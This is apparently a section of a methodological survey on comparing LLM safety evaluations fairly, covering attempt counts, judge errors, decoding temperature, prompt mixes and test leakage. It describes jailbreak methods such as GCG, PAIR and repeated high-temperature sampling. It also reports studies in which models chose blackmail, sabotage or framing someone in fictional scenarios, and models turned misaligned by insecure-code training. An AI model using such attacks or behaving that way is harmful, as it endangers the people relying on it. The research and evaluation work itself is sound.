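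With 392 independent attempts, a method that succeeds on 1% of single attempts has a $1-0.99^{392}$, or 98%, chance of succeeding at least once. A rate of 0.6% on every prompt would give about 90%. The reported scores therefore don't show which method has the better chance on a single attempt, or which would win with equal attempts. GCG goes through 500 versions of its prompt, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would count it as successful if any of 392 of those versions worked. Beyer and colleagues have scored GCG in much this way on a later model, by judging its prompt at every step.

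To find out where the high score came from, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 prompts. They drew 49 answers under each of the 49 settings, which let them separate the effect of the settings from that of repetition. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% under nearly all settings. The any-of-49 rate rose under settings that produced more varied answers, because these gave more prompts a small chance of success. So the gain came from combining varied answers with many attempts.

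Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether simply repeating a request could match more elaborate attacks. Junjie Chu and colleagues (2024) had compared 17 jailbreak methods, each with about 50 attempts per request, against a baseline of sending the unmodified request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline scored 31%, the best method scored 88%, and most of the other methods scored below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each at a very high temperature, at least one attempt succeeded on 83% of them.

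Chouldechova and colleagues caution that they could not use the same judge, so the 83% and 88% are not directly comparable, although they expect the two judges to agree on most answers. With 160 requests, the 83% also has a margin of error of about six points. The result shows that a one-shot baseline was far too weak for judging methods given 50 attempts, but it does not show that repetition is as good as the best method.

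Both cases involve models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest, but the problem remains in newer attacks that spread a request over several conversation turns. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that one such method may outperform another because of better prompts, a better strategy or "simply a larger search budget".

### How judging errors accumulate

Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the measured rate with one attempt per prompt will be 1%. With 100 attempts per prompt and independent errors, the share of prompts with at least one flagged answer will be $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

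Using the same $k$ and the same judge in both arms does not solve this problem. Suppose a second model gives harmful answers 1% of the time on every prompt, and the judge catches all of them. The true any-of-100 rates of the two models are 0% and 63%, but the judge's errors make the measured rates 63% and 87%, which shrinks the gap from 63 points to about 23.

These figures are a worst case in one respect, because judges often repeat the same mistake. A judge that always wrongly flags answers to the same 1% of prompts, and wrongly flags nothing else, adds only one percentage point at any $k$. Researchers can find out which kind of error they have by having a person read the flagged answers for each prompt, stopping at the first one that really is harmful.

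Generation Exploitation's two-stage procedure offers partial protection because its judge saw only one answer per prompt. But the scoring model had the same kind of training as the judge, so it was likely to select harmless answers that the judge would also mistake for harmful ones.

Another approach is to ask the judge several times. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, counted an attack as successful only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so they attribute it entirely to randomness in the judge. They used only ten prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

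Requiring ten matching verdicts removes real successes as well as false ones. If a judge recognises a certain harmful answer 95% of the time, it will do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. The drop in success rate therefore does not by itself establish Monteuuis and colleagues' conclusion that single verdicts inflate success rates. A majority vote would reduce random errors in both directions.

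Lucky guesses cause a similar problem in tests of ability. Dragoi and colleagues describe a set of mathematics problems whose answers can take only 30 values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, an untrained base model reached 100%. They argue that such scores are weak evidence of reasoning, which casts doubt on the reversal that Yue and colleagues found. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard problems. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning. Guessing can therefore explain the perfect score at 8,192 attempts without explaining every reversal at 128.

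### Requiring every answer to be right

The all-of-k rate is the share of prompts on which all $k$ answers are acceptable. It equals the average of $q_i^k$ across prompts, where $q_i$ is the chance of an acceptable answer to prompt $i$. When every answer is either acceptable or harmful, the all-of-k rate for acceptable answers is 100% minus the any-of-k rate for harmful ones. Of the models with a one-shot failure rate of 20%, the one that always fails on the same prompts therefore has an all-of-10 rate of 80%, while the one that fails equally often on every prompt has a rate of 11%.

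With $c$ acceptable answers out of $n$, the unbiased estimate of the probability that $k$ answers are all acceptable is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. The shortcut $(c/n)^k$ is too high on average. For nine acceptable answers out of ten and $k = 5$, it gives 0.59 instead of 0.50. The shortcut therefore makes a model look more reliable when the sample is small, for the same reason that it makes an attack look weaker.

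Requiring consistency can separate models that look almost equal on a single attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right across repeated runs and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

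This drop occurs both because a model may answer the same question differently on another run and because it may handle one variant worse than another. It would therefore be misleading to compare the result with a pure all-of-k rate for repeated attempts at one prompt. The questions are also harder for models than a random set of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model in a test panel had answered wrongly.

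### Which number of attempts fits which threat

The one-shot rate is the relevant figure for a user who asks once. It also suits estimates of total harm in mass deployment, because the expected number of harmful answers is the number of requests multiplied by the one-shot rate, regardless of how failures are spread across prompts. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, ten million requests a day would produce about 100 harmful answers a day. This estimate requires test prompts that resemble the real requests.

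An average is less useful if a single failure would be a catastrophe, because the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment then matters more than the expected number of failures. With a failure rate of 1 in ten million and ten million independent requests, that chance is 63%. The calculation is the same as for an any-of-$k$ rate, with $k$ equal to the total number of requests from all users.

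Feng and colleagues argue that the any-of-k rate at large $k$ is the better measure of the risk from persistent attackers, who can automate thousands of attempts at the same request and need only one success. If a model had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on each attempt at any request, a one-shot test would make it look safe, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts at a request would succeed 63% of the time.

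An any-of-k rate is a fair measure of risk only if the attacker can recognise a success. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex with extra training, which solved 37.7% of problems with one answer. With 100 answers per problem, running tests on the code to find a working answer raised this to 77.5%, while picking the answer the model was most confident in raised it to 44.5%. An attacker can recognise abusive text by reading it and check malicious code by running it. But a novice who wants a dangerous chemical procedure may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, in which case a high any-of-k rate would overstate the danger.

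The attacker may also have fewer attempts than the test allows. A provider that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests keeps $k$ low, at least for attackers who can't easily open new accounts. An attacker who wants to share a prompt with others needs one that works reliably, which is closer to requiring a harmful answer on all $k$ attempts.

Very large values of $k$ make the score useless for comparison, because the score for every prompt with any chance of failure approaches 100%. Dragoi and colleagues propose measuring the share of problems that a model solves at least a fixed proportion of the time, such as 20% or 80%. For harmful answers, the equivalent would be the share of prompts with a failure rate above a chosen threshold. This measure distinguishes a model that fails rarely on every prompt from one that fails constantly on a few, and it does not depend on a particular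 number of attempts.

When the threat involves more attempts than a team can afford to test, researchers have to extrapolate. Feng and colleagues assume that the success rates of individual prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From $n$ attempts per prompt, they estimate the rate at a larger number $N$ as

$$A_N \approx 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

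where $\alpha$ describes how common very resistant prompts are. A smaller $\alpha$ means more of them, so the score rises more slowly. If an attack succeeds on 60% of prompts within 100 attempts, the formula predicts 84% at 1,000 attempts for $\alpha = 0.4$, but 75% for $\alpha = 0.2$. Two arms with the same score at 100 attempts can therefore have different predictions.

In their experiments, predictions of the score at 1,000 attempts based on 100 attempts were off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.) The method's main weakness is its treatment of prompts that never succeeded. A hundred failed attempts barely distinguish a success rate of zero from one in a thousand. The beta distribution gives every prompt some chance of success, so the predicted score always approaches 100% as attempts increase. If one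 model always refuses some requests, the extrapolation will overstate its risk at large enough $N$, even if both arms use the same $N$.

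## Different temperatures and decoding settings

Two arms with the same prompts and the same number of attempts can still differ in how the software picks each word. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the decoding settings determine how the software chooses among them. If $p_i$ is the model's own probability for token $i$, sampling at temperature $T$ uses

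$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and higher ones even out the differences. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Top-p sampling usually follows temperature scaling. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1.

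Suppose a model responding to a harmful request has three possible first tokens, and the first token determines the rest of the answer. "Sorry" begins a refusal, "Sure" begins harmful help, and a stray symbol begins gibberish.

| Setting | "Sorry" | "Sure" | Stray symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (temperature 0) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 88% | 11% | under 1% |
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
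| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| Temperature 2 | 54% | 32% | 14% |

A greedy test would count this prompt as safe, although a quarter of the answers at temperature 1 are harmful. If "Sure" had a probability of 60%, the greedy test would count the prompt as a failure every time. In this simple case, a greedy score is the share of prompts whose most likely answer is harmful, while a sampled score is the average chance of a harmful answer.

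The two scores can rank models differently. Suppose that at temperature 1, model A gives harmful answers 10% of the time on 90 prompts and 80% of the time on 10 others. Model B gives them 60% of the time on 20 prompts and never on the other 80. A scores 17% and B 12% with sampling, but A scores 10% and B 20% with greedy decoding. A developer who sampled from model A before some safety training and used greedy decoding afterwards would see a seven-point improvement even if the training had done nothing.

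Greedy decoding doesn't always produce the model's most common kind of answer. Suppose 40% of answers begin with "Sure" and 60% with "I", and that "I" is followed by "can't" 55% of the time and "can" 45% of the time. The greedy answer is "I can't", but 67% of sampled answers help (40% starting with "Sure" and 27% with "I can").

Temperature matters more when a test allows many attempts. If there are only two possible first tokens and the harmful one has a 1% probability at temperature 1, its probability at temperature 0.7 is 0.14%. On a single attempt, the difference is less than one percentage point. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63% at temperature 1 and 13% at 0.7.

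### Stable averages and unstable prompts

Published measurements seem to disagree about how much temperature matters. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) measured how often language models fulfil 440 unsafe requests, mostly at temperature 0.7. When they retested six open models with greedy decoding, the rates changed by −3 to +5 percentage points, and they concluded that the decoding method had no significant impact on refusals.

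Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, found refusals to be much less stable. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of prompts drew more than one label at temperature 0, 13.9% at 0.3, 16.8% at 0.7 and 19.4% at 1.0. (Many of these flips may be between a refusal and partial help, which is a smaller change than one from refusal to compliance.)

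The 49-setting experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which the one-shot rate stayed steady while the any-of-49 rate climbed, helps explain the difference. The settings varied the temperature, top-p and top-k (which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens). As the temperature rose, the chance of success fell on many prompts, but more prompts went from almost no chance to a small one. Except at the highest temperatures, these changes roughly cancelled out in the average.

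An invented example with 100 prompts shows how all three kinds of result can come from the same model.

| | Low temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful answer on 20 prompts | 100% | 80% |
| Chance of a harmful answer on the other 80 | 0% | 5% |
| One-shot rate | 20% | 20% |
| Prompts with mixed results in five attempts | 0% | 32% |
| Any-of-49 rate | 20% | 94% |

Xie and colleagues measured the one-shot rate, and Larsen measured something like the share of prompts with mixed results. Larsen's measure depends on the number of attempts, as an any-of-k rate does. A prompt whose answer departs from the usual one 5% of the time will show a flip in 23% of tests with five answers and in 64% of tests with 20. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of seeds are therefore not comparable.

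The effects of temperature also depend on the prompts. In Larsen's data, 89% of the copyright requests and none of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 answers across all temperatures had the same label. Temperature will therefore affect results more on a benchmark with many borderline requests than on one where models nearly always refuse.

A small average effect can change which model scores higher in a close comparison. In the retest by Xie and colleagues, Vicuna-7B fulfilled 32% of requests at temperature 0.7 and Llama-3-70B fulfilled 35%. With greedy decoding, Vicuna was ahead, with 37% to Llama's 36%. A test that used a different setting for each model could put Vicuna four points below Llama or two points above it, depending on which model was decoded greedily. With 440 requests, the standard error of such a gap is about three points if the two sets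 of answers are independent, so neither order is well established.

### High temperatures and incoherent text

The average stops being stable at high temperatures. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) varied the temperature for one version of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. It kept top-p at 0.9 and sampled one answer to each prompt in SORRY-Bench and in AILuminate, a larger safety benchmark. Three judges scored the answers: Claude Haiku 4.5 on both benchmarks, SORRY-Bench's own judge, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 2. The table gives the percentage of answers that each judge counted as unsafe or as fulfilling the request.

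| Judge and benchmark | Temperature 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, SORRY-Bench | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| SORRY-Bench's own judge | 14.7 | 12.2 | 15.6 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Haiku, AILuminate | 5.4 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 14.1 | 11.2 |
| Llama Guard 2, AILuminate | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 7.5 |

The scores hardly change up to temperature 1.0. Between 1.0 and 1.3, the unsafe rate more than doubles when Haiku is the judge but falls by almost two thirds with SORRY-Bench's own judge. At 1.6, SORRY-Bench's judge labels no requests as fulfilled, which Latif and colleagues attribute to incoherent text. A developer who tested an old model at 0.7 and a new one at 1.6 could therefore report that the new one never fulfils harmful requests. Larsen suspects a milder form of the same effect at temperature 1.0, where full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%.

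It is less clear whether the answers at temperature 1.3 were really more dangerous. Judges can also mistake meaningless text for harmful text. Chouldechova and colleagues mention an earlier judge that flagged answers that contained only a placeholder or an end-of-text marker, until the researchers filtered them out. Counting incoherent answers separately, and reporting their share in each arm, keeps them from being mistaken for refusals or successful attacks.

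### One finding as a reason for opposite settings

Islam and colleagues tested their Bengali prompts at temperature 0 because of an earlier finding that decoding settings alone could move the safety rates of open models "from near zero to over 95% on the same prompt set". They cite Yangsibo Huang and colleagues' paper on Generation Exploitation, the method that chose the most promising of 392 answers per prompt.

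High scores from that method reflect both the settings and the hundreds of attempts, so they don't show how changing the temperature affects a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues note that their steady one-shot rates partly contradict the original paper's claim that some decoding settings make models more vulnerable.

According to Xie and colleagues, the developers of the benchmark TrustLLM cited the same paper when they chose a high temperature, 1, for generation tasks because it could reveal worst cases. An early version of the MLCommons safety benchmark used 0.01 to make answers less variable, though its developers acknowledged that models might give more unsafe answers at higher temperatures. A reader who compares scores across these benchmarks is therefore also comparing decoding settings.

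Islam and colleagues argue that temperature 0 isolates the model's policy decision from sampling noise. This is mistaken, because a model that helps with a harmful request a quarter of the time does so as a result of its training, and greedy decoding hides that behaviour. The mistake does not invalidate their main result, a 17-point gap between formal and casual Bengali, because both conditions used temperature 0, but the result applies only to greedy answers.

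### Repeated runs at temperature 0

Greedy decoding does not remove all randomness. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result, and that order can depend on which other requests the server is processing. When two tokens have almost equal probabilities, this difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token then follows from a different text.

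This is more likely in longer answers. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, two runs would differ on about 10% of answers with 100 tokens and 86% of answers with 2,000. Latif and colleagues ran the same OLMo 3 model twice with greedy decoding. On SORRY-Bench, 63% of the answers were identical, and the unsafe rate was 3.9% in one run and 3.0% in the other. On AILuminate, 55% were identical, and the rates were 5.4% and 4.8%. The difference between the SORRY-Bench runs is as large as any difference between temperatures from 0 to 1.0 at the same top-p, so one answer per prompt isn't enough to rank those temperatures.

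The effect was larger with VibeThinker-3B, a small model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Safety training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, appeared to raise the model's unsafe rate on 200 harmful prompts by 3 points in one greedy run and to lower it by 5.5 points in another with the same recorded settings. At most one answer in 100 was identical between the runs.

The judge was not the main cause of the change. It scored the saved answers from the second run five times and gave 98.7% of them the same verdict every time. Latif and colleagues attribute the change to how the server processed requests, because answers that differed were typically identical for the first 390 to 522 characters. But the two runs differ by 8.5 points, and the standard error of that difference would be only about 4 points even if every answer were sampled anew. Chance would rarely produce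 so large a gap, so an unrecorded difference in the setup is also possible.

For their main analysis, they instead drew eight answers per prompt at temperature 0.6. The difference between the trained and untrained models was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 1.6. The untrained model's unsafe rate was 15.4%, compared with 7% in the first greedy run. That gap doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because the tests also differed in how many answers the model finished. In the second greedy run, 55 of the untrained model's 200 responses (27.5%) had no final answer, compared with 3% in the sampled test.

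Some variation at temperature 0 comes from the judge. In Larsen's study, 81 prompts got more than one label with Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0, and judge noise alone explains at least nine of them. A greedy score therefore needs repeated runs and an error bar too. Averaging greedy runs reduces this noise, but it still estimates the greedy score, not the average score of sampled answers.

### What to match, and what to do when matching is impossible

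The right decoding settings depend on the claim being tested. A claim about a chat product calls for the settings its users get. If the threat is an attacker who runs an open model and can choose any setting, testers can search for the worst one, using the same list of settings and the same number of answers in both arms.

For most other comparisons, both arms should have the same temperature, top-p and other limits on tokens, number of answers, serving software and reasoning mode. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of the open model Qwen3 with its "thinking" mode off and on, without changing the weights. Turning it on raised the rate of unsafe final answers at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, although the paired test for the largest model fell just short of significance ($p = 0.0535$).

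Equal temperatures do not make two models equally random, because one may start with more concentrated probabilities. At temperature 1.0, Larsen found flips on 12.6% of prompts for Gemma 3 12B and 23.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. With equal settings this is a difference between the models, and a fair test should show it. (Whether each model should instead get its own best setting is a question about tuning, which a later section covers.)

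Some interfaces don't let the tester set the temperature. Xie and colleagues tested most of their models at 0.7 but had to run OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at 1.0 for this reason. If the fixed value is known, as it was there, the simplest solution is to test the other condition at that value too.

An unknown temperature is harder to handle. Latif and colleagues describe all the answers in their safety audit as greedy, but they set no temperature for the commercial models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, which therefore ran at their providers' defaults. In such a case, testers can run the model whose temperature they can set at several plausible values and see whether the conclusion changes.

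On AILuminate, the audit found an unsafe rate of 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and between 4.8% and 6.4% for the OLMo 3 model across all its runs from temperature 0 to 1.0. GPT-5.5 therefore has the lower rate at every OLMo 3 temperature tested, though the gap is somewhat smaller without the blocked and empty GPT-5.5 answers, which the audit counted as safe. On SORRY-Bench, GPT-5.5 scored 3.4%, while OLMo 3 scored 3.0% at temperature 0.7 and either 3.9% or 3.0% at temperature 0, so the order depends on the temperature and on which greedy run the tester reports.

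This check does not show how GPT-5.5 would behave at another temperature. The conclusion should therefore cover only GPT-5.5 at its provider's default on the date of the test, and the tester should report having set no temperature. If the settings remain unequal, one-shot rates are safer to compare than any-of-k rates, because small chances of failure add up over many attempts.

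## Different prompt sets and prompt mixes

Two arms with identical settings can get different scores because they answered different prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of easy prompts, which ask for something harmful outright, and to 40% of hard prompts, which disguise the request. On a test with 80% easy and 20% hard prompts, its expected failure rate is $0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 40\%$, or 9.6%. On an even mix it is 21%, so an A/A test with one of these mixes in each arm would have an expected gap of 11.4 points.

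A change of mix can also hide a real improvement. In the table, the new model is better on both kinds of prompt.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | 80/20 mix | 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 40% | 9.6% | 21% |
| New model | 1% | 30% | 6.8% | 15.5% |

If the developer tested the old model on the 80/20 mix and the new one on the 50/50 mix, the failure rate would appear to rise from 9.6% to 15.5%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

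### Reweighting to a common mix

The remedy is to calculate a failure rate $r_c$ for each category $c$ in each arm, then average the rates with the same weights $w_c$ in both:

$$R = \sum_c w_c\, r_c, \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1.$$

Demographers reweight in the same way when they compare death rates in countries with different age structures. Reweighting needs only the existing results by category, but it can make the score noisier. If the old model answered 800 easy prompts and 200 hard ones, reweighting to an even mix raises the standard error from 0.8 to 1.7 points, because the 200 hard prompts then count for half the score.

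A model that does better than another in every category also does better overall under any mix used for both. Otherwise, the ranking can depend on the category weights, so the weights should fit the claim. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that if the prompts reflect the harmful requests users actually send, the scores measure how often a system misbehaves in real use. Equal category weights don't measure this, because they give a rare kind of harm as much influence as a common one.

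The two kinds of weighting can give quite different figures. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, tested language models on harmful requests in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional dialects. They report a pooled rate, in which every prompt counts equally, and an average over eleven categories of harm. For the model ALLaM 2, the pooled rate is 4.4%, while the category average over all six forms of Arabic is 6.8%. (The pooled rate also includes a leftover group of prompts that fit none of the categories.)

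The weighting also affects how much the dialects seem to matter. For Qwen 3.8 27B, switching from standard Arabic to a dialect raised the pooled failure rate from 1.4% to between 2.5% and 3.6%, but the category average rose from 1.3% to between 3.4% and 5.9%. Much of the difference comes from intellectual property, a small category in which the failure rate rose from 3.0% to as much as 33.1%.

Reweighting cannot correct for a category missing from one arm. If the new model in the first example had answered only easy prompts, its failure rate on the 80/20 mix could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%. That rate would be lower than the old model's 9.6% only if the new model failed on fewer than 44% of hard prompts. The developer can report that threshold or limit the comparison to easy prompts.

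Averaging over whatever categories each arm happens to have is worse. ALLaM 2's category average was 7.4% in standard Arabic and 8.3% in Moroccan Arabic. Without the intellectual property prompts in the Moroccan arm, that arm's average would be 5.1%, and the switch to Moroccan would seem to make the model safer by 2.3 points. Dropping the category from both arms gives a fall of 0.8 points, which is a fair comparison for the ten remaining categories. (The original rise of 0.9 points is within the margin of error, so even its direction is uncertain.)

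Reweighting also assumes that prompts in the same category are equally difficult in both arms. Two studies may each have a "hate speech" category, one with crude requests and the other with carefully disguised ones. Chouldechova and colleagues object to comparing categories within a study for a related reason. Current practice has no principled way to match the difficulty of, say, adult content and hate speech prompts, so a higher success rate for one may only mean that its prompts were easier.

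### An alignment benchmark with different questions in each arm

Differences in question sets are sometimes deliberate. Emergent misalignment concerns questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data, so EMERGE, the benchmark introduced in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, removes questions on that data's topic. For example, requests for malware are given to a model trained on bad medical advice but not to one trained on insecure code. If fewer than 100 of the roughly 400 questions about a behaviour remain, the benchmark drops that behaviour from the model's average.

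The benchmark compares each fine-tuned model with its original version on the same questions, and all eight models trained on a given dataset also answer the same questions. The ranking of models is therefore like-for-like, but comparisons between datasets are weaker because each dataset's average leaves out the behaviour it teaches. The benchmark expresses the change in each behaviour as a fraction of the distance between the original rate and 100%. The average change is 0.33 for a dataset that teaches sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 0.31 for one that teaches hallucination. These averages cover different behaviours, which could explain the small gap. Averaging only the behaviours included in both would show whether it does.

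The same study shows that the choice of questions can matter even when every model answers the same ones. It also tested the fine-tuned models on eight standard open-ended questions, with the same judges and scoring threshold. The two question sets ranked 21% of dataset pairs in opposite orders. Models trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions, although their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Part of the disagreement may instead arise because the eight-question score is a rate after training, while the benchmark's score is a change from the original model.

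*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that whether a repair seems to work can depend on the test prompts. The study trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then tried to repair it by training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. On the standard questions, the repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers. With a coding system prompt that resembled the insecure-code training data, it was still substantially misaligned on two of the eight questions. Testing the model with the coding prompt before the repair and without it afterwards would therefore overstate the benefit.

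### Subsets of public benchmarks

Jailbreak studies often use only part of a public prompt set. Beyer and colleagues list studies that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, including earlier work by some of their own group. The usual reasons are to save computation, to concentrate on harder examples or to remove poor prompts. In many cases, the studies describe the selection badly or not at all. (Readers can also mistake a subset for the full benchmark, as a later section shows for the mathematics test MATH.)

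Evaluating on a random subset of the prompts only adds noise, but evaluating on only the hard prompts changes the estimand. In the first example, a team that kept only the hard prompts would report 40% for a model that scores 9.6% on the full set.

Selection biases the comparison more when it depends on one arm's results. Suppose two identical models each give a harmful answer to any prompt 20% of the time. A team sends 500 prompts to the first model, keeps the 100 or so that draw a harmful answer, and sends only those to the second. On this subset, the first model's recorded failure rate is 100% and the second's is about 20%. Collecting fresh answers from the first model removes the gap in this example. But if the models tended to fail on different prompts, the subset would still contain too many of the prompts that the first model tends to fail on.

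Testing on a small subset of prompts saves one team money but can raise costs for everyone else. An attack's score on 50 prompts is weak evidence of how it compares with an older attack tested on 100 different prompts, so later researchers have to rerun the older methods on their own selection. Beyer and colleagues propose that new benchmarks include a small, fixed development set for quick experiments and a full set for headline claims. They acknowledge that researchers might start to treat development-set results as sufficient, and they ask reviewers to insist on the full set for key claims.

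They also present the case for small sets. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so a large set could exclude academic groups. Fifty prompts were enough for one study to show that attacks adapted to each model succeed very often. If an attack succeeds on all 50 prompts in a random sample, the rule of three puts its true success rate above about 94%. Another study found that 100 carefully chosen questions were enough to closely estimate scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with over 15,000 questions.

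These are good reasons to accept small samples when the effect is large, but they don't justify comparing two methods on different small samples. The MMLU result also concerns knowledge questions, so it may not carry over to jailbreaks. A fixed development set would keep most of the savings while giving every method the same prompts.

*SalamahBench* shows how to report results when a team cannot run the full test on every model. The benchmark has 8,270 requests, each written in six forms of Arabic, for a total of 49,620 prompts. Abdelnasser and colleagues ran the full set on four models and only the standard Arabic prompts on three others, with the same decoding settings and safety classifiers. They reported the three models separately in an appendix. Readers can compare all seven models on standard Arabic, but should not compare a score from all six forms with a score from standard Arabic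 alone. For the model Karnak 1, that difference in prompts alone would create a gap of 3.3 points in the category average.

The comparison between dialects depends on the translations preserving the harmful request. Gemini 3.5 Flash produced them, and native speakers have so far checked only a sample of 120 Egyptian translations. This limited checking matters less for comparisons between models, because all the models in the full test received the same translations.

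*Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of frontier models, goes further by fixing its entire safety test before running any model. Every model receives the same 11,167 cases. The paper warns that its scores are not comparable with those in the papers that supplied its prompts, because it mostly uses subsets of those prompts and has its own grading procedure. The comparison between models may still be unfair, because GLM-5.2 generated test prompts and was also one of the models tested.

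### Training data close to the test

If one arm's training data resembles the test, its score may improve more than its behaviour elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this with fictional scenarios in which a model could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The team then trained it on similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well.

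| Training data | Misalignment rate on the test |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios with good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar scenarios with better ethical reasoning in the answers | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Training on a much smaller dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, lowered the score just as much and produced better results in an audit. The low score was therefore better evidence of general improvement when the training data looked less like the test.

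The same problem affects comparisons between released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on blackmail scenarios, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training. Kutasov and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only production models trained this way, so readers can identify which comparisons on the blackmail test to distrust.

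OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar pattern when documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI are added between a model's initial and final training. The two kinds of document led to different behaviour on tests close to the training data, but the difference largely disappeared on tests of ordinary chat and of tasks with tools.

Leakage can also come from the answers an attack tries to produce. Many automated attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin its reply with a fixed phrase, usually some version of "Sure, here". A model that has learned to avoid this phrase can defeat the attack without being much safer in general. Beyer and colleagues tested several models on a harmless request for a blog post about a software library. A number of safety-trained versions still assigned the phrase an extremely low probability, probably because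 similar phrases appeared in their training data.

This is indirect evidence, because the check used a single prompt and did not measure how often attacks succeed. The defence R2D2 is a clearer case. Its developers trained it against the attack GCG, and it also resists other attacks that aim for a fixed phrase, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request. R2D2 would therefore look better in a comparison based only on GCG than in one that also included PAIR.

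A held-out test set, reserved for the final evaluation, allows a fair comparison only if researchers exclude it from the training data of every condition. Suppose two defences each fail on 30% of unfamiliar prompts and never fail on prompts from their training data. If the first defence's training data contains none of the test prompts and the second's contains half of them, their measured failure rates will be 30% and 15%.

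*Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) avoids this mismatch by retraining its baselines. It limited their training data to harmless requests and direct harmful ones, to test how well each method copes with unfamiliar jailbreaks. For SafeChain, one of the baselines, this meant using only part of the original dataset. This makes the comparison of training methods fairer, but it doesn't show how the new method compares with SafeChain as originally released.

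Public prompt sets often borrow from each other with small changes, so removing only exact copies of test prompts is not enough. *Chain of Risk* (2026) combined prompts from seven public sources and removed near-duplicates, identified by the share of words and word pieces that two prompts have in common. It then set aside 2,000 prompts for testing, with each source represented in proportion. This keeps the test prompts out of the data used to build the paper's safety method, but the models under test may already have been trained on them, since the sources were public.

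Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing new held-out prompts regularly, perhaps every quarter. New prompts reduce leakage, but they may also be easier or harder than the old ones. Researchers would therefore need to run both arms of a comparison on the same release, rather than compare a new model's score with an older model's published score.

Leakage can also inflate attack scores. If researchers choose the best of many jailbreak templates by trying them on the test prompts, the winning template's score tends to be too high, like the best of several private scores on Chatbot Arena. Testing all the compared attacks on fresh prompts removes the bias.

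### Prompts that do not measure harm

Even a shared, unseen prompt set is of little use if answering its prompts isn't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 prompts in Junjie Chu and colleagues' comparison of jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 types of policy violation. Without any jailbreak, models answered 31% to 52% of the prompts overall, and 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content. One adult content prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which the providers' policies don't forbid under any reasonable reading.

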